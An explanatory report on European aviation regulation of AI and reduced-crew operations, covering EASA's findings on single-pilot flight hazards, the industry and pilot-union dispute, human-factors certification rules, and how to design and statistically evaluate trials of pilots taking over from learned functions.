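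The project found that the case for equal safety was not good enough, which is sufficient reason not to remove a safeguard. The researchers did not measure a higher accident rate, and fatal airline accidents are too rare for any simulator trial to measure a difference. There was even less evidence on SiPO. Because SiPO removes the second pilot for the whole flight, it is a bigger step than eMCO, and it would be odd to accept it while the case for eMCO remained unproven.

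#### The hazards

AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the project found current cockpit technology could not adequately reduce the risks from incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking. Each of these problems makes it harder for a person to take over.

Another hazard for a resting pilot is sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor judgement that follow waking. EASA already addresses this in its guidance on controlled rest, which lets one pilot nap in the seat while the other flies. The guidance limits rest to 45 minutes, to keep the pilot from sleeping too deeply, and calls for 20 minutes of recovery before that pilot has control of the aircraft. A pilot in eMCO might sleep longer and wake from deeper sleep.

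At a typical cruising speed of 490 knots, an airliner covers about 300 kilometres in those 20 minutes. Even a quick return may not be enough. The captain of Air France 447 returned from his rest break about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he had missed the start of the problem, and the crew never regained control. A resting pilot could help with a slow problem, such as a medical diversion an hour away, but designers can't count on that pilot for decisions needed in the first few minutes.

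The aircraft also needs a way to detect that the lone pilot is incapacitated. A simple system might ask the pilot to press a button every ten minutes and wake the other pilot if there was no response within a minute. A pilot who lost consciousness just after pressing it would go unnoticed for 11 minutes. The resting pilot would then need a recovery period after waking, so more than half an hour could pass before a fit pilot had control. Sensors that track eye movements could respond sooner, but each false alarm would wake the resting pilot and leave them more tired for the landing.

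Even a healthy lone pilot could be overloaded. When a system fails today, one pilot can fly while the other works through the checklist and talks to air traffic control. In eMCO, one pilot would do all of this and also decide whether to wake a colleague, and might delay waking them in the hope of solving the problem alone. A rule that certain alerts always wake the resting pilot would remove that decision.

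#### What the findings mean for learned functions

The project used the current cockpit as its reference, so its conclusion is about people and conventional automation, not learned functions. The table separates the hazards from what a learned function might change. The last column is inference, not a project finding.

| Hazard | Does it depend on machine learning? | What a learned function might change |
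|---|---|---|
| Incapacitation | No | It could detect the condition sooner, with some false alarms |
| Fatigue and drowsiness | No | It could detect drowsiness, but might leave the pilot with less to do |
| Sleep inertia | No | It could wake the pilot earlier if it can predict the problem |
| Loss of cross-checking | No | It could check the pilot's actions, but might share faulty data with other systems |
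| High workload after a failure | No | It could take over some tasks, then add to the workload if it failed too |

AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reported that EASA wanted flight decks to have systems for managing workload, monitoring the pilot's health and detecting security threats before it would reconsider eMCO. Machine learning could help with all three, and EASA's Level 2B example of a virtual co-pilot already assumes a reduced crew. But a learned function would have its own limits, and if it helped justify removing a pilot, the applicant would have to show that it still worked in the emergencies where the remaining pilot most needed it.

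### The dispute over reduced crews

Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to review whether single-pilot commercial flights were feasible, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on Project Connect, which aimed to have one pilot in the cockpit for most of a long-haul flight by 2025. According to EASA's summary, the manufacturers argue that existing automation already lets one pilot manage long stretches of the cruise, and that better systems could be combined with new procedures and training. Supporters also point out that a 1950s airliner carried a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator as well as two pilots, and that equipment gradually took over the work of the three non-pilots.

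Those earlier crew reductions always left two people who could fly the aircraft and check each other, but the next would leave only one, at least while the other slept. A second pilot matters most in the rare hour when something goes wrong, so a quiet cruise does not show that one is unnecessary. In the Forbes BiH article, Tony Lucas, an Airbus A330 captain and president of an Australian pilots' association, makes a similar point about how fast such situations develop.

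Manufacturers can better handle incapacitation by having the aircraft land itself. Garmin's Autoland, which the US authorities first approved on a small aircraft in 2020, can activate when the pilot stops responding, choose an airport and land there. It shows that an aircraft can reach a safe state when nobody is able to fly it, though landing a small aircraft in an emergency is much easier than landing a full airliner at a busy airport.

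Capasso, Reis and colleagues (2021) proposed that onboard automation and a pilot in a remote cockpit on the ground work together to land an aircraft whose only pilot was incapacitated. The ground pilot would already be awake, but would have to learn the flight's situation from scratch and would depend on a radio link. If one ground pilot covered many flights, two of the pilots onboard would rarely fall ill at once, but a fault in the link could affect every flight at the same time.

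Pilot associations want two pilots on the flight deck throughout the flight. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* presents the pilot as an independent decision-maker who keeps flights safe in unpredictable conditions. The argument is particularly strong for takeovers, because a second pilot who is awake and watching doesn't need an alert, a briefing or 20 minutes to recover. Two pilots can still share the same mistake, as the co-pilots of Air France 447 did, which weakens the claim that a second pilot guarantees safety but doesn't show that one pilot would do as well.

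The association's wider position on AI is harder to defend. It told Halldale that humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority". *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) reports a similarly firm stance in a joint paper with the international pilots' federation, IFALPA. Taken literally, this would rule out even a Level 2A system that decides to go around and lets the pilot overrule it. It would also be hard to reconcile with conventional flight controls that block some pilot commands to prevent a stall. A narrower position that no system should hold authority a pilot can't take back in time would be easier to defend and test.

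The European Cockpit Association also warns that commercial pressure can distort certification, citing the Boeing 737 MAX, and wants experts from outside EASA to help identify the risks. Both 737 MAX accidents happened with two pilots at the controls, so they are better evidence about pressure and poor design than about crew size. Pilot associations have their own interest in keeping pilots' jobs, but the proposal is still sound because outside scrutiny would guard against both that interest and commercial pressure.

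EASA holds that the safety case must come first. Its rulemaking document on eMCO, which set out the industry's plans, already required an equivalent or higher level of safety before such operations could be allowed. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) links the pause to strong opposition from unions and expects Airbus to continue its research. The pilots' statement, in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, calls the result "not a final verdict".

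No trial can prove equal safety for very rare accidents, so manufacturers could object that EASA's test is impossible to pass. However, aviation authorities routinely accept safety cases that combine analysis, testing and experience in service. Manufacturers could also fairly criticise the study's scope, because judging eMCO by today's cockpits ignores the technology meant to make it safe. They can address this by building and testing the new cockpit.

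According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, proposed Issue 03 would let systems run in "shadow operations" to collect real-world data, which could provide some of that experience. A learned function intended for eMCO could run on ordinary two-pilot flights, with no authority, and record every time it would have woken the resting pilot. After enough flights, the manufacturer would know how often the function would have woken the pilot unnecessarily and how often it missed a problem that the crew noticed. The manufacturer would still need separate trials to find out how well a pilot flies after being woken.

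EASA's work on Level 3 does not mean it has accepted smaller airline crews. Level 3 also covers drones with nobody on board, for which landing in an empty field may be an acceptable response to a failure. A learned function that replaced an airline pilot would probably need development assurance level A or B, which Issue 02 excludes for now. A manufacturer would have to overcome that exclusion and also show that the reduced crew was safe.

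## Testing the crew and the system together

The three-second reaction time in the taxiing example was an assumption, as is any warning time that an applicant chooses before pilots have tried the design. Trials with crews show whether such assumptions are correct. Aircraft manufacturers have an established way of running these trials, although EASA and industry developed it for conventional equipment. Suppliers to air traffic control have methods to choose from, but no rule requires them to use one.

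### The method for flight decks

CS 25.1302 has been part of the specifications for large aeroplanes since 2007. The applicant must show that trained crews can do their tasks safely with the equipment, both when it is used alone and when it is used with everything else on the flight deck. EASA explains in Issue 02 that paragraphs (a) to (c) aim to prevent errors by making the flight deck usable, and that paragraph (d) deals with the errors crews still make.

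Paragraph (c) is the most relevant to takeovers. It requires equipment behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous", and the design must let the crew intervene in a manner appropriate to the task. A learned function could be predictable to an engineer but not to a pilot. A frozen model normally gives the same output for the same input, but a pilot who has watched the aircraft taxi past a hundred wet patches under its control cannot tell that it will swerve at the next one. One way to test this is to pause the simulator occasionally, ask the pilot what the function will do next, and compare the answer with what the function does.

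The accompanying guidance, AMC 25.1302, covers controls, the presentation of information, system behaviour and the management of crew error. EASA notes that nobody can predict the probability of a crew error, so applicants don't have to quantify it as they do for component failures. Instead, they show that a crew can notice a mistake and recover from it.

How much evidence the applicant needs depends on how novel and complex the equipment is and how closely it interacts with other systems. The applicant can compare the design with one already approved, describe it, analyse it, evaluate it with crews or test it. An evaluation may use a mock-up or simulator that differs from the final product, whereas a test uses equipment that conforms to the final product. Comparison will rarely help with a learned function, because so few have been approved.

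The difference between an evaluation and a test is also larger than usual for a learned function. Early in development, scripting the function's mistakes is a good way to try out an alert. For example, designers can make a runway outline drift left on cue. But the trained model may make mistakes that nobody would think to script, so the final tests should use the frozen model.

Testing with airline pilots who have ordinary experience and the planned amount of training would give a fairer result than testing with the manufacturer's test pilots. Test pilots know where the function is weak and spend much of their working life in simulators, so their reaction times would probably make the design look better than it is.

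EASA considers CS 25.1302 and its guidance a valid starting point for Level 1 and a basis for further requirements at Level 2. Helicopters have an equivalent specification, and EASA has applied the same requirement to gas airships and vertical take-off aircraft through special conditions.

### Air traffic control

Regulation (EU) 2017/373 has rules on air traffic controllers' stress, fatigue, rosters and use of psychoactive substances, but none on human factors in the design of their equipment. EASA points out that when a service provider assesses the safety of a change, it considers people from a safety perspective, "not necessarily from a human factors perspective".

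Suppose a conflict-resolution tool sometimes stops updating during a trial, but the controllers still keep all the aircraft apart. The safety assessment could record a success even if several controllers did not realise the tool had stopped and were simply lucky with the traffic that day. A human-factors assessment would also examine what the controllers knew.

EASA instead recommends two methods, SESAR's Human Performance Assessment Process and Eurocontrol's human factors case. Neither sets a fixed pass mark for a takeover that a supplier can use, so the service provider and its authority have to agree on one before the trial. They could use the conditions in CS 25.1302(c), since controllers need predictable equipment and a way to intervene as much as pilots do.

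### Involving users before the trial

Under Objective CO-05, the applicant should document how it collects input from end users and considers it during development. Under EASA's means of compliance, user representatives should also take part in planning, design, validation, verification and approval. Waller's slides also link CO-05 to whether users find the concept of operations acceptable.

Pilots can spot an unworkable handover on paper, before anyone builds a simulator. A captain might point out that the system returns the steering at the point where ground control usually changes the route. EASA doesn't require the applicant to adopt every suggestion, but a useful record would give the objection, the decision and the reason for it. An entry with only the words "pilots consulted" would not show that anyone had considered the captain's objection.

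The representatives should not be the subjects of the final trial, because after two years of helping to design the alerts, they know what each one means and when to expect it. They can help write the scenarios and judge the results, while crews new to the system do the runs.

### What the draft rules may require

EASA's notice for NPA 2025-07 doesn't describe the evidence applicants would need from crews, but it says EASA expects the new material to maintain the current level of safety. That suggests comparing crews who use the function with crews who do the same job without it, which is harder than asking pilots whether they like the system.

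Article 9, in the part of the AI Act behind the NPA, sets a more specific test requirement. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. If EASA applied this to crew trials, an applicant would have to state before the first run what share of takeovers could be late. CS 25.1302 doesn't require such a figure. If the NPA does, the requirement would probably be in its provisions on risk assessment or human-centric design, two of the subjects that Halldale lists.

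### What experiments have tested

HAIKU, a research project funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme, explored six uses of AI, two each in cockpits, air traffic control and airports. They include the startle, diversion and remote tower assistants from *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, which were all at a fairly early stage.

The startle assistant never takes control from the pilot, so it has none to return. It might still help a pilot take over more safely from another system, because a startled pilot may not know where to look. Researchers could test this by comparing pilots with and without the assistant, including some runs in which it points to the wrong instrument.

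The tower assistant comes closer to handing control back to the controller, who steps in when something abnormal happens, such as an aircraft going around or failing to leave the runway. The controller would therefore take work back just as the traffic became harder to manage. A useful trial would measure how soon the controller noticed the problem and whether the distraction worsened the handling of other aircraft.

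The paper's results cover how useful the design teams found its requirements, but not how well pilots and controllers performed with the prototypes. Designers can agree with every requirement and still produce an alert that pilots miss. The requirements are broader than EASA's objectives because they also cover organisational practices, staff competence and well-being.

The Eurocontrol paper also explains why it would be risky to wait for experience in service. After airlines introduced "glass cockpits", which replaced dials with electronic displays, automation contributed to a series of accidents. The industry learned from these accidents over many years, but AI may change too quickly for that approach.

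In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study outside HAIKU, Zhang, Feger and colleagues had 32 professional pilots handle diversions with different kinds of AI support. One kind recommended an airport, while another supplied relevant information continuously during the flight. Pilots decided faster when they had both, and the continuous support helped them think beyond the system's limits. The pilots made the decision in every case, so the study provides evidence about teamwork but not about takeovers.

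Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower workload. When it missed a conflict, they were better at detecting that conflict if they were working without the aid. This suggests that people monitoring a good tool can be less prepared for its failure than people doing the job by hand.

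Two studies of airline pilots are relevant to the design of any takeover trial, though neither involved machine learning. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 pilots familiar emergencies, both presented as in training and unexpectedly. The pilots responded well and similarly when they expected the events, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events surprised them.

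In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

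| Study | Participants | Did a person take over from a learned function? |
|---|---|---|
| HAIKU startle assistant | Licensed pilots | No, the pilot is in charge throughout |
| HAIKU tower assistant | Licensed controllers | The design calls for it when traffic departs from normal |
| *Beyond Recommendations* | 32 pilots | No, the pilots made every decision |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | Experienced controllers | No, they had to find conflicts despite an imperfect conventional aid |
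| Casner, Geven and Williams | 18 airline pilots | No, they responded to conventional emergencies |
| Casner and colleagues, 2014 | 16 airline pilots | No, they flew with less conventional automation |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports on cockpit AI systems that developers demonstrated in Cologne in September 2026. Public demonstrations like these add little evidence about takeovers, because the person giving them usually knows what the system is about to do. One unannounced failure in a simulator would reveal more about how a takeover goes.

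### A test plan for a taxiing function

A trial could use the earlier example of an aircraft taxiing towards a snow-covered centreline, assuming the function is Level 2A. At the same speed of 20 knots, and with the same three-second reaction time and braking, the aircraft needs 57 metres to stop after the alert sounds.

The trial should include runs in which the monitor works and runs in which it doesn't.

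| Scenario | What happens | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alert | The alert sounds 60 metres before the snow | Time to first correct action, distance left when the aircraft stops |
| Late alert | The alert sounds 40 metres before the snow | Time to first correct action, deviation from the taxi path |
| Missed alert | The function follows a tyre track away from the centreline, with no alert | Time from the start of the drift to the first correct action, greatest deviation |
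| False alert | The alert sounds although the centreline is clear | Whether the crew stops unnecessarily, response to the next real alert |
| Ordinary run | Nothing goes wrong | Number of unnecessary takeovers |

In the late-alert runs, most crews can't stop in time. Braking takes about 26 of the 40 metres, which leaves the pilot 1.3 seconds to react. A pilot who takes three seconds to react will stop about 17 metres into the snow. The applicant should therefore judge these runs by whether the pilot takes the steering and keeps the aircraft on the taxiway.

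The missed alert tests whether the crew is supervising the function. If the aircraft drifts sideways at 0.3 metres a second and its wheels start 4.5 metres from the edge, they reach it after 15 seconds. A pilot who spends ten of those seconds reading a chart has five left. The crew should handle its normal radio calls and checklists during the test, because pilots who only have to watch the function would notice the drift sooner than they would in service.

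The applicant also has to define the correct action before the trial. For example, a pilot might take the steering within a second but not realise that the function still controls the thrust. If the trial measured only the time to the first movement, this would count as an excellent takeover. After each run, the assessor could ask both pilots who or what controlled the steering, thrust and brakes, and compare their answers with the recorded data.

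The applicant can tell crews that failures may occur without saying when or which, but after the first failure they will be looking for another and will be harder to surprise. Given the results of Casner, Geven and Williams, each crew's first failure is the most realistic. If 30 crews are divided equally among late, missed and false alerts, only ten will meet each type first. Later runs are still useful for comparing alert designs, as long as the applicant reports them separately.

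### What 30 runs can show

Even if all 30 crews respond correctly in their first run, that doesn't show that failed takeovers are very rare. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even a design with a 10% failure rate would have a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of a perfect record in 30 runs.

This is usually expressed as a 95% upper bound, the failure rate *p* at which *n* trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives the bound.

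| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 30 runs would raise the bound from 9.5% to about 15%. The bound assumes that the runs are independent, so three runs by each of ten crews would be weaker evidence than one run by each of 30 crews. It also applies only to the conditions in the trial, so 30 runs without a failure on dry taxiways in daylight would not limit the possible failure rate at night.

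Reaction times have the same problem. The average can be two seconds even when a few pilots take eight and leave the taxiway as a result. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of pilots respond within three seconds, the applicant needs 59 runs with no slower response.

A modest bound on the crew's failure rate can still be useful, because the trial doesn't have to show that the function rarely fails. The assessors cause the failure and measure how the crew responds. If service data or analysis shows that a takeover is necessary once in 1,000 taxi journeys, and crews fail in at most 10% of takeovers, then at most one journey in 10,000 ends in a failed takeover. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take either 299 runs without a crew failure or a function that requires a takeover one-tenth as often. For some designs, adding a backup or reducing the taxi speed will be cheaper than testing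 another 269 crews.

### Recording what happens in service

Once the function is in service, the fleet produces far more takeovers than any simulator trial. A fleet that makes 200,000 taxi journeys a year, with one takeover per 1,000 journeys, would produce 200 takeovers a year. If none of them failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.5%. The applicant can use these cases only if the recordings show what the crew did.

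Under Objective EXP-09, the applicant should provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the end user. EASA distinguishes three uses for the recordings:

- The airline or other operator monitors whether people are using the system safely, as part of its safety management.
- The applicant looks for deviations from expected behaviour, including drift in the inputs away from the domain it assumed.
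- Official investigators reconstruct an accident or serious incident.

For routine monitoring, the data should be enough to establish what each deviation was, when it happened and how severe it was. It should also be enough to reconstruct the inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it, and to follow trends. Airlines already do something similar through flight data monitoring, which is compulsory for some large aeroplanes and doesn't need a crash-protected recorder.

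After an accident, EASA expects investigators to be able to identify when communication, cooperation or collaboration between the system and the user "was degraded". That may require recordings of the user's conversations with other people, or even images of what the user did at the workstation. EASA doesn't repeat this expectation for routine monitoring, where the text refers more generally to deviations when the system operates alone or with a user. An applicant that interpreted the monitoring text narrowly could learn from its data that the aircraft left the centreline, but not that the captain had spent the previous ten seconds disputing the displayed route.

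The recording should stop automatically "when or after" the system is no longer operating. This rule is a particular concern for takeovers, because a recording that stops when the function disengages includes the alert but not the pilot's response. On an airliner, the flight recorder may capture that response, but a smaller aircraft might not have one. The applicant can avoid the problem by recording until the pilot has had stable control for, say, 30 seconds.

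An analyst who searches the recordings only for alerts will also overlook cases where the system should have alerted the crew but didn't. To find these, the analyst has to look for takeovers and path deviations with no alert before them. Some takeovers will have an innocent explanation, such as a captain who prefers to steer the last few metres by hand, so somebody has to ask the crew. Pilots will answer more frankly if the airline doesn't use their answers to discipline them.

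### What aviation professionals think

EASA surveyed 231 aviation professionals about how acceptable they find AI in their work. They took part in the three weeks before the survey closed in January 2024, rating eight hypothetical scenarios from 1 to 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance. The overall average was 4.4 (Berlenga, 2025, *Ethics for AI in Aviation*). The report was published on 4 September 2025, about 20 months after the survey closed (Agence Europe, *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*).

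The most widely quoted result, as given by CAPA, is that 66.7% of respondents rejected at least one scenario. EASA's summary gives two thirds, which would be 154 people, but the report's more detailed section gives 171 out of 231, or 74%. Either figure makes respondents seem more hostile than they were, because they had eight chances to object. If 85% of respondents supported each scenario and their objections were independent, about 73% would still reject at least one.

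The deskilling scenario, in which an AI system takes over an air traffic controller's role, scored lowest, with 3.62 for comfort. Respondents were convinced that without practice they could not recover the situation manually if the technology failed. A system that takes control and starts a go-around automatically scored 4.27 for acceptance, which is barely positive.

Respondents were also wary of a system, similar to the one proposed in the Proxima use case, that monitors a pilot's heart, brain activity and eye movements to judge workload. Of those who answered, 52% would accept it and 35% would not. Trust that the data would stay private averaged 3.86 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the midpoint of 4, although Berlenga treats 3.5 as the midpoint. The same distrust could make pilots resist the voice and video recordings that would show why a takeover went wrong.

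Survey respondents disagreed with EASA's position that the end user remains accountable at Level 2. They assigned 39% of the accountability to the organisation that deploys the system and only 6% to the end user. EASA's slides on the survey show that 98.3% wanted regulation of teaming with AI, the highest share for any scenario in the slides.

The respondents were mostly senior people who already worked with AI, and EASA recruited them partly through its own AI community. The published profile doesn't give the number of pilots or controllers, although EASA asked respondents to imagine being one in the scenarios. EASA plans to survey the general public next. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* describes a 2026 survey with five scenarios, including aircraft that taxi themselves between runway and terminal, and reports that the answers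 will not decide whether EASA approves a system.

A trial can establish whether controllers would fail to recover, which a survey can't. Crews in a trial before approval have fresh manual skills because they have been doing the job by hand. An applicant could repeat the late-alert and missed-alert runs with crews who have used the function for two years and compare the results. Going by the 747 study, the repeat trial should test decisions in particular, such as which way to turn at the next junction, because pilots may lose those skills before they lose the ability to steer.
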